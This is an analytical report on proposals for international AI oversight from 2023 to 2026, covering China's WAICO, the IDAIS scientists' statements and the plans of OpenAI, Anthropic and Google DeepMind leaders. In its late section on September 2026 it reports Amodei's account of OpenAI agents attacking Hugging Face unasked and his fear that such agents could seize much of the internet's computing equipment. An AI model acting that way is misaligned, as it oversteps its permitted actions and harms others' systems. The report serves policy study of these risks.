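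A year later, at the same conference, China published a thirteen-point plan that the Carnegie Endowment describes as emphasising multilateral collaboration. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in full by Xinhua, calls AI a possible "international public good". Much of the plan concerns infrastructure, data, industry and access to technology. The point on safety supports risk testing, sharing information about threats, emergency responses and ways to trace AI services. The plan also backs the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, which governments were still negotiating at the time. It does not propose giving anyone the power to demand information from a developer or a state.

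Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at that conference, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. More than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended, according to Fudan University. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* listed training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models among WAICO's offerings. Xi then promoted the proposal at the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where the United States skipped the leaders' session, according to Tanner and colleagues.

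China supported talks in 2023 on an institution to govern AI, but less than two years later it proposed one for cooperation on AI. It never withdrew the 2023 wording, though it put its diplomatic effort into the cooperation body.

### WAICO's members and legal status

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that has its seat in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xi announced its creation the next day and called it an important milestone in the history of AI. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation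 organization* (2026).

Five more governments (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, gives the fullest account of the agreement. It lists 37 members in early August: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. The list does not include India or any member of the G7 or the EU.

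Some governments joined both WAICO and rival projects. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June, WAICO in July and the Call for Control in September. Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Call. WAICO membership is therefore poor evidence that a government opposes stronger oversight or has sided with China against the United States.

In August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, SESEC reported. The Standing Committee of China's parliament ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to a decision carried by the Beijing Daily. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first country to ratify, that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China would push to get it operating (Xinhua). Later that month the Russian prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the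 agreement, Vesti.ru reported.

It is unclear whether the agreement took effect in 2026, or when. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives the date as 26 November, but it gives the same date for Mishustin's decree and may have confused the two.

### How WAICO differs from the IAEA

Under the founding agreement, as SESEC describes it, a Council of members takes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can join, and the Council can admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO has three priorities:

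- building members' capacity through training, joint research and technological cooperation;
- matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them;
- helping the UN carry out the Global Digital Compact and its development goals.

The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI. The table compares these tasks with the IAEA's work.

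| Function | IAEA | WAICO, as accounts of the agreement describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing evidence | Publishes technical and safety studies | Joint research, but no described role in assessing risks |
| Convening states | General Conference and Board of Governors | Council |
| Setting standards | Nuclear safety standards | Harmonising technical standards |
| Collecting incident reports | Receives reports of nuclear accidents | None described |
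| Testing | Samples and measures nuclear material | None described |
| Inspecting sites | Wherever safeguards apply | None described |
| Restricting or halting activity | Can withdraw its own help and report a state | None described |
| Help with peaceful uses | Technical cooperation programme | Main task |

WAICO resembles the promotional side of the IAEA without the safeguards. If Zambia, a founding member, wanted an AI system to identify crop diseases from photographs, WAICO could find a supplier, help adapt an open-source model and train Zambian staff to maintain it. If researchers elsewhere then found that the same model gave useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, the Council could discuss the problem, but the published accounts describe no power to demand the developer's test results or stop anyone from releasing the next version.

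Unlike the nuclear treaty, WAICO offers help without requiring inspections in return, which probably appeals to many members. Members still do not know how much help they will get. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all of these places went to WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year.

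WAICO's Council can set up working groups, which would let the organisation expand its work somewhat. One group could compare methods of testing models. Adding inspections would be much harder. China is the only member with several frontier developers, so almost all inspections would be of Chinese companies in China, which hosts the organisation. China would have to accept inspections voluntarily, because the other members could not easily force them on the organisation's founder.

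WAICO could have a good deal of influence without inspecting anyone. If member states bought AI for hospitals and schools according to standards agreed in Shanghai, Chinese suppliers would probably find those standards easy to meet. SESEC left open whether WAICO would become genuinely plural or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards by default. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article, argued that the organisation does not need formal authority to shape how countries use AI. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) linked WAICO to the progress of Chinese models, which were catching up with American ones as Beijing sought to set the rules for AI.

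Founding WAICO is also hard to reconcile with China's view that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Caixin Global (2026) noted that WAICO operates outside the UN system, even though one of its three priorities is to support the UN. A separate treaty let China start with willing partners instead of waiting for all 193 UN members. But WAICO also gives China an alternative if UN talks go badly, which may reduce its interest in strengthening UN bodies.

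### Inspection, verification and limits in the official texts

None of China's main texts on AI governance from 2023 to 2025 accepts inspection by an international body, and the published accounts of the WAICO agreement do not mention inspection. The texts support testing, tracing and human control but leave them to individual governments or voluntary cooperation, so a country could carry out all three without letting a foreign evaluator examine a model.

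China already checks AI at home. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register if their service could influence public opinion. Much of the review concerns political content, but the rules let the state examine a product before the public uses it. In his speech of 17 July 2026, Xi said that China would improve its laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", according to China Economic Review.

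In the same speech, Xi warned other countries against defining national security too broadly in AI, which The Business Times read as a rebuke to American policy. The conference's practical results were also mostly about development. Tanner and colleagues reported that China's planning agency released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, one of which was security governance.

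China's clearest acceptance of a limit on AI came in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on any way to check that either country was complying.

The most promising step on model testing came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. At the ITU's summit in Geneva in July 2026, it launched an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Common tests would help any future inspectorate because developers and foreign governments would find the results harder to dispute, but pooling tests does not give anyone the right to test an unwilling developer's model.

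Beijing's emphasis on sovereignty is the main obstacle to going further. A Chinese position paper on cyber governance from the week of WAICO's launch promoted cyber sovereignty and each state's freedom to choose its own AI technologies. CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia, argued that in practice this means deferring to state control of information. An evaluator testing a Chinese model for dangerous abilities might also discover what the government had made developers suppress, so the country's censors would have their own reasons to keep foreign evaluators out.

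Since October 2023, China has supported gathering evidence, holding meetings, setting standards and helping developing countries. It has also said that states should discuss creating an international AI institution, but it has not accepted outside verification.

### What Chinese scientists have signed

Several prominent Chinese experts want stronger measures than the official texts contain. Their views are recorded mainly in the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, have been regular signatories, alongside Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio.

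The Oxford statement, dated 31 October 2023 (IDAIS, 2023), asked governments to register models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. It also proposed red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. Before release, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross those lines.

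These demands cover most of the stronger functions of an IAEA-style agency, but the signatories assigned those functions to national governments and asked only for a "coordination process" at the international level. Their shutdown rule would be hard to reconcile with China's support for open-source AI, because nobody can reliably delete a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The signatories recognised part of this problem and wanted registration to cover open-source copies.

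The group went further in Beijing in March 2024, in a statement that listed red lines such as AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, and AI that substantially helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. Countries would write their own rules to prevent this, and an international audit would check them against a common standard. A country that failed the audit could lose access to global markets. The signatories, who included the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms. Together, these proposals amounted to an endorsement of an IAEA-style agency.

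The Venice statement of September 2024 proposed building international oversight of AI in stages. States would begin by agreeing on emergency preparations and bringing their national AI safety authorities together in an international body. That body would ensure that every member had a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires", which are capability levels at which a developer must show that its model is safe. It could later set standards for verification. In the meantime, new funds would pay for research into ways for countries to check each other's claims.

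Yao, Zhang and Xue all signed the Venice statement. It leaves international verification to a later stage, so it is more cautious than the Beijing statement and by itself would count as qualified support. The signatories were cautious because they thought methods for checking AI claims across borders still needed a lot of work. In Shanghai in July 2025, the month Li Qiang proposed WAICO, many of the same experts called for verifiable red lines and an international coordinating body with technical expertise, neither of which is among WAICO's published tasks.

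Other Chinese experts have put more weight on different problems:

- Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has concentrated on relations with Washington. At an event before the Paris summit in February 2025, she said that worsening relations were harming cooperation on AI risks. She also defended open-source models as safer because more people can find their faults.
- Yi Zeng, who had suggested a Security Council working group in 2023, later served on the UN Advisory Body with the law professor Zhang Linghan. The body's decision not to recommend an agency does not establish what either of them thought.
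- Xue Lan has described AI governance as a "regime complex", a crowded field of overlapping institutions in which none is clearly in charge. That is a reason to doubt that one more institution would bring order, although Xue himself signed statements calling for one.

*From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu founded, presented WAICO mainly as a way to give developing countries more representation and a stronger voice. This is much closer to the government's case than to the IDAIS statements.

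These experts have ties to the Chinese government. Fu spent decades as a diplomat, and Xue has led a government committee on AI governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. The association brings together existing Chinese institutions and serves as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its founders have access to officials, but their signatures do not commit the state. In more than two years, the government has not adopted the Beijing statement's international audit.

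### Sincere support or a free gesture?

China looks better by comparison with Washington, whatever its intentions. Semafor's Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept UN oversight if it became a real possibility.

China could plausibly accept an international AI agency with inspectors. It has supported a UN role in governing AI since 2023, through several changes in American policy. It also has a strategic interest in verification, because inspectors could tell Beijing what American companies were doing with their computing power. China already accepts international inspectors in other fields. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and later placed some civilian nuclear sites under safeguards, and inspectors from the Organisation for the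 Prohibition of Chemical Weapons regularly visit its factories.

China may instead support oversight because it expects never to face it. As long as the United States refuses, China can praise UN governance without saying which of its data centres it would open to inspectors. Similarly, China has long said that it favours a biological weapons treaty with verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, so nobody has found out how intrusive a system China would accept. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, also suggested a commercial motive, since a country that sets standards can strengthen its technological lead.

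China's conduct when Washington was more willing gives some support to the sceptics. In May 2024 the Biden administration backed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe-risk thresholds. China did not sign it, even though it was not binding and required no inspections. This is only one case, and China may have objected to a summit series run by Western allies, but it had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the previous summit six months earlier.

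Much of what China did in 2026 fits both explanations. Voting for the UN panel required little of China because the panel cannot examine a developer. Ratifying the WAICO agreement gave it an organisation with its seat in Shanghai. Inviting rivals to join also required little, since no published part of the agreement would make China open a laboratory to inspection even if they accepted. In the autumn Beijing invited the European Commission, according to Zerkalo.az, which cited a Brussels outlet. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that China would welcome the United States, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

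China would provide better evidence that its support is more than a gesture if it accepted outside scrutiny without waiting for the United States. For example, the government could let evaluators from another country test a leading Chinese model before its release and publish their findings. It could also invite WAICO members to carry out a trial inspection of one large data centre, or ask Chinese developers to report serious incidents to a body abroad.

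Negotiations offer another test. During the 2027 consultations on the Global Dialogue, China could propose wording on verification that would apply to its own companies. It could also offer mutual checks in the AI dialogue that it and the United States announced in September 2026. If China refused mutual checks, its reasons would be harder to interpret, since Beijing might distrust American inspectors and still accept international ones. If the United States agreed to UN inspectors on equal terms and China then insisted that each country check its own developers, that would confirm the sceptics' doubts.

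## Company leaders' proposals, 2024 to September 2026

Most of the developers an international agency would inspect are American companies, and their leaders' proposals differed. OpenAI asked for an agency in 2023, gave the idea less attention from mid-2024 and returned to it in 2026. Anthropic wanted a strong American regulator first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind initially proposed several international bodies and later proposed one under US supervision. By September 2026 all three chief executives also supported some way of slowing frontier development together.

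### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

At a summit of governments in Dubai in February 2024, Altman again proposed the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. In May he said on a podcast that such an agency should make sure the most powerful systems passed reasonable safety tests, as aircraft must. He preferred an agency to detailed legislation because he thought anything lawmakers wrote would be wrong within a year.

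On 25 July 2024 Sam Altman published an article in the *Washington Post*. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, summed it up as a call for democratic AI to defeat authoritarian AI. Altman wanted the US government to improve cybersecurity, invest in infrastructure and consider new models for governing AI globally. An IAEA for AI was now only one of those models. Another would link the national safety institutes and create a fund to help countries that followed democratic rules pay for computing power. GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

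The companies' message changed further after Trump returned to office. In March 2025, Axios (2025) wrote that leading developers had stopped "begging for regulation" and now talked about the policies they needed to grow and beat China. On 8 May, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how much a heavy-handed, European-style prior-approval system would harm America's chances in the AI race, and Altman replied that it would be disastrous.

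Two years earlier, he had suggested to another Senate committee that the government might license the most capable models. He did not withdraw his support for an international agency in 2025, but that support was hard to reconcile with his new answer, because OpenAI's 2023 plan would have let an international authority restrict how widely a company deployed a model. An authority that decided this before release would be giving or refusing prior approval.

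### OpenAI's return to the idea in 2026

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman said the world might need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate AI, and especially one able to respond quickly as circumstances changed, Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. The IAEA is a poor model for speed. Its inspectors began investigating undeclared nuclear work in Iran in 2003, but its Board did not report the case to the UN Security Council until 2006. If an AI agency took three years over a case, the developer would have replaced the models under investigation before the agency finished.

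Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters on 13 May 2026 that the United States should use its lead in AI to create a global governance body with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He spoke hours before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. He proposed putting the US Commerce Department, which houses the American testing institute, at the centre of the body.

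Neither government was likely to welcome this plan. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI three months earlier, and China wanted it to go mainly through the UN. Still, Lehane offered China membership, whereas Altman had offered it only a dialogue in his 2024 article.

In June OpenAI published one plan for the United States and another for the world. The US plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposed a stronger national testing institute and a federal framework that drew on state safety laws. The international plan, a memo by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an organisation through which countries could act together, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

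That wording leaves open who would decide on a slowdown. The organisation could order one itself, which is the strongest of an agency's seven functions, or it could only check that developers were keeping to a slowdown their governments had agreed. Checking would require inspection but no power to give orders.

Altman spoke first among the executives at the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June. The executives discussed his idea of an international forum, possibly led by the United States, that would set standards for advanced models. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Lehane said afterwards that those present had been "coalescing" around a forum for "the different democratic countries". That description would exclude China, which he had wanted as a member five weeks earlier.

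An OpenAI official told reporters that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The Board brings together finance officials who agree on common rules and review each other's progress, but it is not based on a treaty. Carney's comparison therefore suggests something much weaker than the IAEA. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and somebody could enforce them.

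### Access to models as an incentive

Altman set out the forum in more detail in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. The United States would lead it, and government representatives would sit on it alongside independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). He also wanted it to act as a check on developers and on the commercial pressure to race. He modelled it on the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

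According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the forum would get countries and companies to comply by requiring its certification for access to frontier models and markets.

For example, a government that wants to join might write the forum's standards into law. The forum's experts check that the country's regulator can test models and that its data centres are secure, then certify the country. Its banks and hospitals can then buy the newest models. If a start-up there trains a frontier model, it needs a separate certificate before it can sell the model in other member countries. If the government later stops enforcing the standards, the forum suspends the country's certificate, the banks and hospitals lose access to new models, and the start-up loses its foreign customers. The government therefore has a reason to let evaluators in, even if no treaty requires it to.

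Access to models resembles the nuclear bargain, and access to markets works like the EU's AI Act. These incentives could work fairly well on a country that buys its AI from abroad. They would put less pressure on China, which has its own developers and a huge home market. China's open models would also give an alternative to countries that the forum turned away.

The incentives would be weakest against the United States. Nobody could threaten to withhold American models from Americans, so the forum could put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic only through their foreign sales, and the American government would be leading the forum. SiliconANGLE also noted that any such rules would be hard to put into practice because companies train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. The forum would need inspectors, or very cooperative companies, to know whether a certificate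 was still deserved.

The offer of access was timely because, days before the Évian lunch, the Trump administration had cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lehane told reporters in Évian that common standards could be a path to "continued access to the frontier models". A government that had just lost access might badly want this guarantee. But its reward for following the rules would be the right to buy products from OpenAI and its competitors, and only the US government could promise not to cut off access again.

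Chesterman and Hall thought the forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise alone. But they found it striking that Altman's article, published days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, did not mention the UN.

| OpenAI proposal | Members | Powers | Means of enforcement | Role for the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* article, July 2024 | A US-led coalition of democracies, in dialogue with China | Norms for developing and using AI | As one option, money for computing power | None reported |
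| New Delhi speech, February 2026 | International, no list | Coordination and rapid response | None reported | None reported |
| Lehane's briefing, May 2026 | The United States as leader, China as a member | Governance aimed at safer systems | None reported | None reported |
| Altman and Pachocki's memo, June 2026 | International, no list | Coordinated action, including a slowdown | None reported | None reported |
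| *Financial Times* article, July 2026 | Countries and companies that follow the rules, under US leadership | Standards, analysis and certification | Access to models and markets | None |

The July forum had the clearest means of enforcement of the five proposals. It could certify developers, which is a form of verification, but it would have an American leader and could exclude any state that did not accept its rules. OpenAI's position in July 2026 was therefore qualified and narrower than its 2023 endorsement.

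### Anthropic's preference for a national regulator

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that he would like AI to advance more slowly, but that it was very hard to get an enforceable deal for both America and its adversaries to slow down. Hassabis, who shared the stage with him, also favoured a slower pace. According to Semafor, both men said during 2026 that their companies could not slow down alone.

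At Davos, Amodei proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China. He argued that Chinese developers would fall behind without them, and that a few Western companies could then agree among themselves on the pace of AI development. *2028*, a paper his company Anthropic published in May 2026, argued that the United States and its allies had only a limited time to secure their lead over authoritarian governments.

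In an essay that January, Amodei wrote that domestic laws should start by making every frontier developer disclose its safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted the law to go much further. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the worst risks would take, so early laws might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had shown that frontier models were dangerous enough to regulate.

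He modelled his proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Developers of models above a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test those models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release, but could not use this power for any other reason. The law would have to protect developers against political favouritism. The testers could be government staff or private firms that the government authorised and inspected. Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said federal law should override state law only on the safety functions that the federal law covered.

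This regulator would perform several of the stronger functions of an IAEA-style agency, but only for the United States. Abroad, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies that would coordinate safety rules, share chips and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. Each member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", so no international inspector could overrule a government.

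Amodei and Altman both hoped to attract countries by controlling access to something valuable. Amodei would also control access to chips, which countries need to build their own frontier models. For many developing countries, losing access to chips would be a heavier penalty than losing a subscription to a foreign model. Such control over chips is also close to what the Group of 77 had complained about in May.

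Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might "perhaps relatively soon" look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need harsher measures, but he did not want to design those measures yet. His position in June was qualified on both timing and membership. Early that month, Anthropic also said it would be wise to have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI research. Gizmodo's headline described this as a call for an international watchdog, though a government could have that option without creating an agency.

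### Hassabis's smaller body

In 2025 Hassabis described an arrangement with three parts. An international research centre like CERN would work on the most advanced AI and try to make it safe. A body like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere. A more technical version of the UN would let many countries help decide how to use the results. He thus endorsed an IAEA-style agency, going beyond his October 2023 view that an auditing body might follow one day.

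In July 2026 Hassabis published a plan that needed far less international agreement. Axios compared his proposed standards body to FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, which writes rules, examines its members and can fine them, and a federal agency oversees it. Similarly, the AI industry would fund Hassabis's body, which would answer to the federal government.

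At first, developers would submit their models for review before release voluntarily. Later, the government could require models to pass the review before they could be sold in the United States. This would also apply to French or Chinese developers selling there, which may be why some reports called the plan international.

The new plan was easier to carry out, since Congress and a few companies could set up such a body without asking any other government. It gave other governments no say in the rules. The companies would also pay their own examiners, so a lot would depend on how closely federal officials watched the body.

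Jack Clark of Anthropic called the framework "excellent". Altman also praised it, although his and Amodei's own proposals differed from it. Altman's forum would certify countries as well as companies, and Amodei's regulator would have the power to block models from the start. They agreed that outsiders should test frontier models, but had not settled who should make the final decision.

### Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Nvidia

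Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and xAI's Elon Musk both endorsed Hassabis's standards body, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. This is at most qualified support for an IAEA-style agency, because backing a body under American supervision does not commit either of them to letting other governments inspect American companies. Musk had earlier supported a domestic measure, California's SB 1047, in August 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.

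Meta's position was unclear. Its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, attended the G7 lunch, and Axios had heard that Mark Zuckerberg was writing a memo of his own.

Nvidia does not appear to have stated a clear position on an international agency in this period, although the company would be important to one. OpenAI's 2023 plan depended on tracking computing power, and Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised American export controls, which limit where Nvidia can sell. He would not necessarily oppose a register of chips, since a register need not limit sales.

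### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The one-sentence letter asked the US government to help build the tools needed to verifiably slow AI development, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP, a Washington think tank, interpreted the letter as a call for the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

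akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list from the first day, counted 1,134 signatories. Of these, 267 were anonymous, which suggests that nearly a quarter had some reason not to put their names to it. The total soon passed 1,290. Senior people signed too, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement across the field" on the need for such tools. OpenAI's Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, 6abc reported.

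The dilemma in Axios's title explains why people who build AI would ask a government to restrain them. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors and barely delays AI as a whole. If all the leading companies slow down, each can keep its position and gain time for safety work. But each would also gain by secretly continuing at full speed, so none can rely on the others' promises unless somebody can check them. The same reasoning applies to countries, and it is the companies' best argument for international verification.

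The signatories did not say who should operate the brake. An IAEA-style agency could do it, or American and Chinese officials could check each other under a bilateral treaty. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since started a rival company, used a comment beside his signature to ask developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for either arrangement.

### The proposals of September 2026

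By September OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for binding American rules and saying that frontier development might have to slow. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements covering only the few laboratories with the most capable systems. He said OpenAI would also push for "compatible international approaches" to measuring AI and to deciding when development should slow or stop, but he did not propose an international body to apply them. This was less than Altman had asked for in July, because governments could use compatible rules without giving anyone the power to check another country's developers.

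Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He argued this partly because AI was now helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since about the start of the summer. His other reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

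He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful AI from the weak models of the time. He believed current models were much better subjects for this research, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

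1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access its own employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and study how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law can forbid such agreements between rivals, so they would need the government's help.
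3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

The evaluators in the first step would do some of what IAEA inspectors do, and might see more of a developer's daily work than a visiting inspector could. But they would be there at Anthropic's invitation, not under a treaty, and the company could in principle end their access. If a law required the access and an international body chose the evaluators, the step would become full verification.

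For the third step, Amodei described four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. One level was a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. His model was the SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to limit their nuclear missiles. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reported that he considered a global pause unlikely.

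The New Indian Express column doubted that the missile precedent would work. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The column also cited the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but left out underground tests. A speed limit on AI would probably need inspectors inside the data centres, or chips that report what they are doing.

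The column also pointed to a tension in Amodei's plan, since he wanted the United States to slow down while chip controls widened its lead over China. It cited a mathematical model of a race between two countries, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the trailing country sprints to overtake it. The researchers found that greater fear of a catastrophe in the trailing country prevents this, but having fewer chips does not. If they are right, showing Beijing the evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack could do more for a slowdown than tighter export controls. Amodei, however, wanted the controls to lengthen the lead so that democracies could slow down without falling behind, even if China refused to slow down.

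Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support soon after the essay appeared, and that Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Two companies had now promised outsiders some access that no law or treaty required, but neither had endorsed a new international agency.

### Did leaders propose distant bodies to avoid domestic rules?

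Critics suspect that company leaders favor a global agency because it would take years to build, while domestic laws could bind them much sooner. OpenAI's record up to 2025 supports this suspicion. In June 2023 *Time* reported that the company had lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was calling for global rules. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. In May 2025 Altman told senators that prior approval, the strictest form of regulation, would be disastrous.

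Greg Brockman, who had signed OpenAI's 2023 call for an agency, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's main AI safety bill. Brockman donated as an individual, so his donation is not proof of what OpenAI wanted, but he was one of its most senior leaders.

Altman's stated reasons for a global body are nevertheless sound. A California law cannot stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model, and detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly. These are reasons to have international rules as well as national ones, but they don't explain why a company would oppose national rules in the meantime.

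The charge does not fit Anthropic well. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, but his company supported later safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in June 2026 he called for an American regulator that could block Anthropic's own models. He was more willing to accept domestic rules than to believe that international ones could be enforced. The body Hassabis proposed in 2026 would also start under American supervision.

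All three companies also face the suspicion that they want rules that will keep competitors out. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, and that a start-up does not. Lehane replied that the rules should cover only a handful of rich laboratories, and that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. That protects small companies only while they stay small, and OpenAI's 2023 exemption had the same weakness. An agreed slowdown could also help the leaders by making it harder for anyone to overtake them.

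OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they called for a slowdown, which complicates the question of their motives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked whether the calls were about safety or strategy, and recalled that Boeing had hidden the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Warning that a company's models are dangerous can also advertise how powerful they are. But investors buy shares in such companies expecting rapid growth, so a slowdown could also lower the share price.

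OpenAI's lobbying changed in 2026. On 9 September Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned and announced support for four California bills, including one on independent assessment of AI risks and another on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and said a recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider. The change weakens the claim that the company only wanted distant rules. However, all four bills had already passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor's signature, so OpenAI's support for domestic regulation will be more convincing when it backs a strict bill that legislators could still vote down.

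## The September 2026 call for an institution and the US refusal

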